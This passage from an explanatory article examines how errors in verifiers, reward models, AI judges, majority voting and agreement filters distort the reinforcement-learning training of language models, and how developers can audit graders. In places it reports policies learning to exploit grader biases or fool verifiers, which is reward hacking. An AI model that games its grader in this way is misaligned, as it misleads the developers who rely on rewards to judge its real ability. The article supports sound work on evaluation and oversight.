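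Trusted grades on the training task also don't show whether training has damaged performance on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which errors in the reward lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Why graders need testing on the policy's current outputs

A grader's error rate depends on what it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve the same problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier mentioned earlier, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once.

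The weaker models' wrong solutions often contained contradictions or arithmetic slips. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looked sound. The same decline appeared when the verifiers were models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

If the verifier accepted 95% of right solutions from both models, Youden's J would be 0.63 for the weaker model and 0.12 for the stronger one. The average gap in training reward between right and wrong solutions would then be about four-fifths smaller for the stronger model.

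Difficulty mainly affected how the verifiers judged correct solutions. The earlier figures for correct solutions wrongly rejected, 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, appear to describe GPT-4o, not the Qwen verifier. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake.

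A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, so their figures suggest how a grader might drift but don't measure drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's grades with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small Qwen model wrote during training, and found hardly any drift. The average reward stayed four to six percentage points below true accuracy throughout. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and policies in the earlier study of planted biases sometimes took more than 400 steps to start exploiting a bias.

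An audit before training can still show where errors will occur if the policy keeps making the same mistakes. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted the wrong ones that passed the weak tests. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards each task produced during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false rewards. But an audit of old outputs can't reveal a trick the policy hasn't learned yet. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

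### Stored random errors become permanent

The remedy for one failure can cause another, and so can ordinary data handling. Suppose a program grades a policy on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random each time. J is 0.8 on every question, and the policy slowly learns all 1,000 answers. Now suppose the program applies its answer key without error, but the key has the wrong answer to 100 questions. J is 1 on the other 900 questions and −1 on those 100. The average is still 0.8, but a policy that learns the questions one by one will learn 100 wrong answers, and more training will reinforce them.

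Reward models can memorise stored errors too. Pan and colleagues show that if graders mislabel a particular item with probability ρ, the expected training loss on it is

(1 − ρ) × loss for the right label + ρ × loss for the wrong label

When ρ is high, the wrong label dominates and the model learns it. A model that learns a general rule can resist scattered errors, as the digit classifiers did. It is less able to resist errors on isolated facts, or on similar items that share the same wrong label.

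The way a developer organises the work can create such a pattern. If each annotator sees the questions in random order, tiredness adds scattered errors. But if everyone grades the legal questions last, and tired people favour the shorter answer, the reward model learns to prefer short legal answers. Training then magnifies that preference. By the formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), if the bias shifts the difference between two answers' scores by 0.2 points and the KL penalty is 0.1, training changes their relative odds by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

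New labels for a random part of the dataset would reveal these errors, but asking the trained reward model again would not.

### Majority voting can make the hardest grades worse

Suppose each grader is right 80% of the time on four out of five questions, but 40% of the time on the rest, where a plausible mistake misleads most graders. If they err independently, voting has the following effect.

| Grades per question | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
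|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 9, majority verdict | 98% | 27% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, but on the misleading questions it falls by 13 points and J falls from −0.2 to −0.47, so the push towards the wrong answer more than doubles. If the developer stores only the majority verdict, they also lose the evidence that graders were divided. Storing the vote counts would at least show which questions to send to an expert.

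The same thing happens when a policy votes on its own answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and on 73.33% of the harder AIME 2024 problems. Average accuracy can hide the damage. In another study of majority-vote training, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, yet their average first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

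### Discarding disagreements removes hard tasks

A developer who distrusts voting may instead keep only the tasks on which graders agree. Suppose each grader is right 95% of the time on a dataset's 800 easy tasks and 65% of the time on its 200 hard ones.

| Rule | Easy tasks kept | Hard tasks kept | Hard share of the dataset | Grades bought per hard task kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, one grader | 800 | 200 | 20% | 1 |
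| Two graders must agree | 724 | 109 | 13% | 3.7 |
| Five graders must agree | 619 | 24 | 4% | 41 |

The remaining labels are more accurate, but the policy gets little practice on the tasks the developer most wanted it to learn. Filtering out disagreement also makes oversight more expensive, because each usable grade on a hard task now takes 41 grades. With two graders, 22% of the hard tasks that pass the filter still have wrong labels, because both graders made the same mistake. If graders share their mistakes, requiring more of them to agree removes disputed tasks but not the shared errors.

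Checking suspicious items is slower than deleting them, but it loses fewer useful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these questions had wrong answer keys. The others were difficult, or depended on an image or on another question that the models couldn't see. Deleting all of them would have removed the two errors, but also the questions that best tested the models' ability.

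### A cheaper grader can hide the problem

Replacing expensive experts with an AI judge can introduce systematic errors that the experts did not make, even as it lowers the price of grading and improves the results of a regrading test. If the judge always gives the same output the same grade, regrading shows no random scatter, even when the grades are wrong.

The damage appears only after training. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which a policy's best score was 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model judged its programs and 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model did. In another study, researchers took a model designed to grade individual reasoning steps and used it as a cheap grader for whole solutions, and the policy's score on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

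Finding and correcting a cheap judge's errors requires trusted grades, which offsets some of the savings. A developer should therefore count the cost of regular audits before choosing the cheap judge.

### When no trusted grade exists

Some tasks have no better grader to consult. If 60% of experts accept a new proof, the proof may be correct and the other 40% wrong to reject it, or it may be incorrect and the 60% wrong to accept it. Asking more experts would make the percentage more precise but would not show whether the proof is correct.

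Contradictions can still show that graders make errors. Suppose that for each of 100 compounds, a model writes one argument that the compound is stable and another that it is unstable, and different experts judge each argument. If they accept both arguments for 30 of the compounds, at least 30 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong, a minimum error rate of 15%, even if nobody knows which compounds are stable. The true rate could be much higher, because experts who share a wrong theory don't contradict each other.

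A developer can also change something that shouldn't affect the grade and see whether the grade changes. Gupta and Joshi describe an earlier audit by Xin, who rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. Four versions of common answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and every rejection was certainly an error. This method can also expose exploitation. When researchers in one study rephrased a policy's answers, it lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a model grading its reasoning steps. Tests like these find errors about form, but rewording an answer won't reveal a grader's factual errors about chemistry.

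Planting flaws comes closer to testing whether graders judge substance. The developer takes work that seems sound, inserts a known mistake, such as a reversed inequality in a proof, and counts how often graders find it. The test should also include unaltered sound work, because a grader who rejects everything would catch every flaw. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) shows the value of such controls. It describes a verifier built to correct answers to questions about past conversations. The verifier repaired 3 of 12 wrong answers that it could have fixed. But when given 58 correct answers, it changed 19 of them and made 11 wrong, so the paper rejected it.

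People can plant only the flaws they think of. A policy trained against the same graders may make subtler mistakes, so the graders probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes than of the planted flaws.

Two reviewers working separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one finds 30 real flaws, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer has then found 40% of the first one's list. If the reviewers find flaws independently, the second has also found about 40% of all the flaws, so there are about 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. Together they have found 38, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The estimate would be the same if there were another 50 flaws that neither reviewer could recognise.

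Developers can watch for some warning signs during training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, rejection rates, disagreement among verifiers, and outputs with unusually high rewards but little independent support. A sudden change shows developers where to look, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong. For example, rejection rates fall both when a policy improves and when it learns to fool the verifier.

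The best evidence may come after someone acts on the output. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes improvements to language models and a reward model predicts how well each will work. Between stretches of training, the researchers test some of the current proposals that the reward model rates highly and add the results to the records it uses for later predictions. The number of real trials does not grow with the number of proposals graded, which limits the cost.

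Testing the highest-rated proposals is a good way to catch false acceptances, because a proposal that exploits a grader's error would be rated higher. But it can't reveal good proposals that the grader rejected, because nobody tests them. To measure false rejections, a developer has to test a few rejected proposals chosen at random, which is reasonable for a small computer experiment but could be dangerous for a drug.
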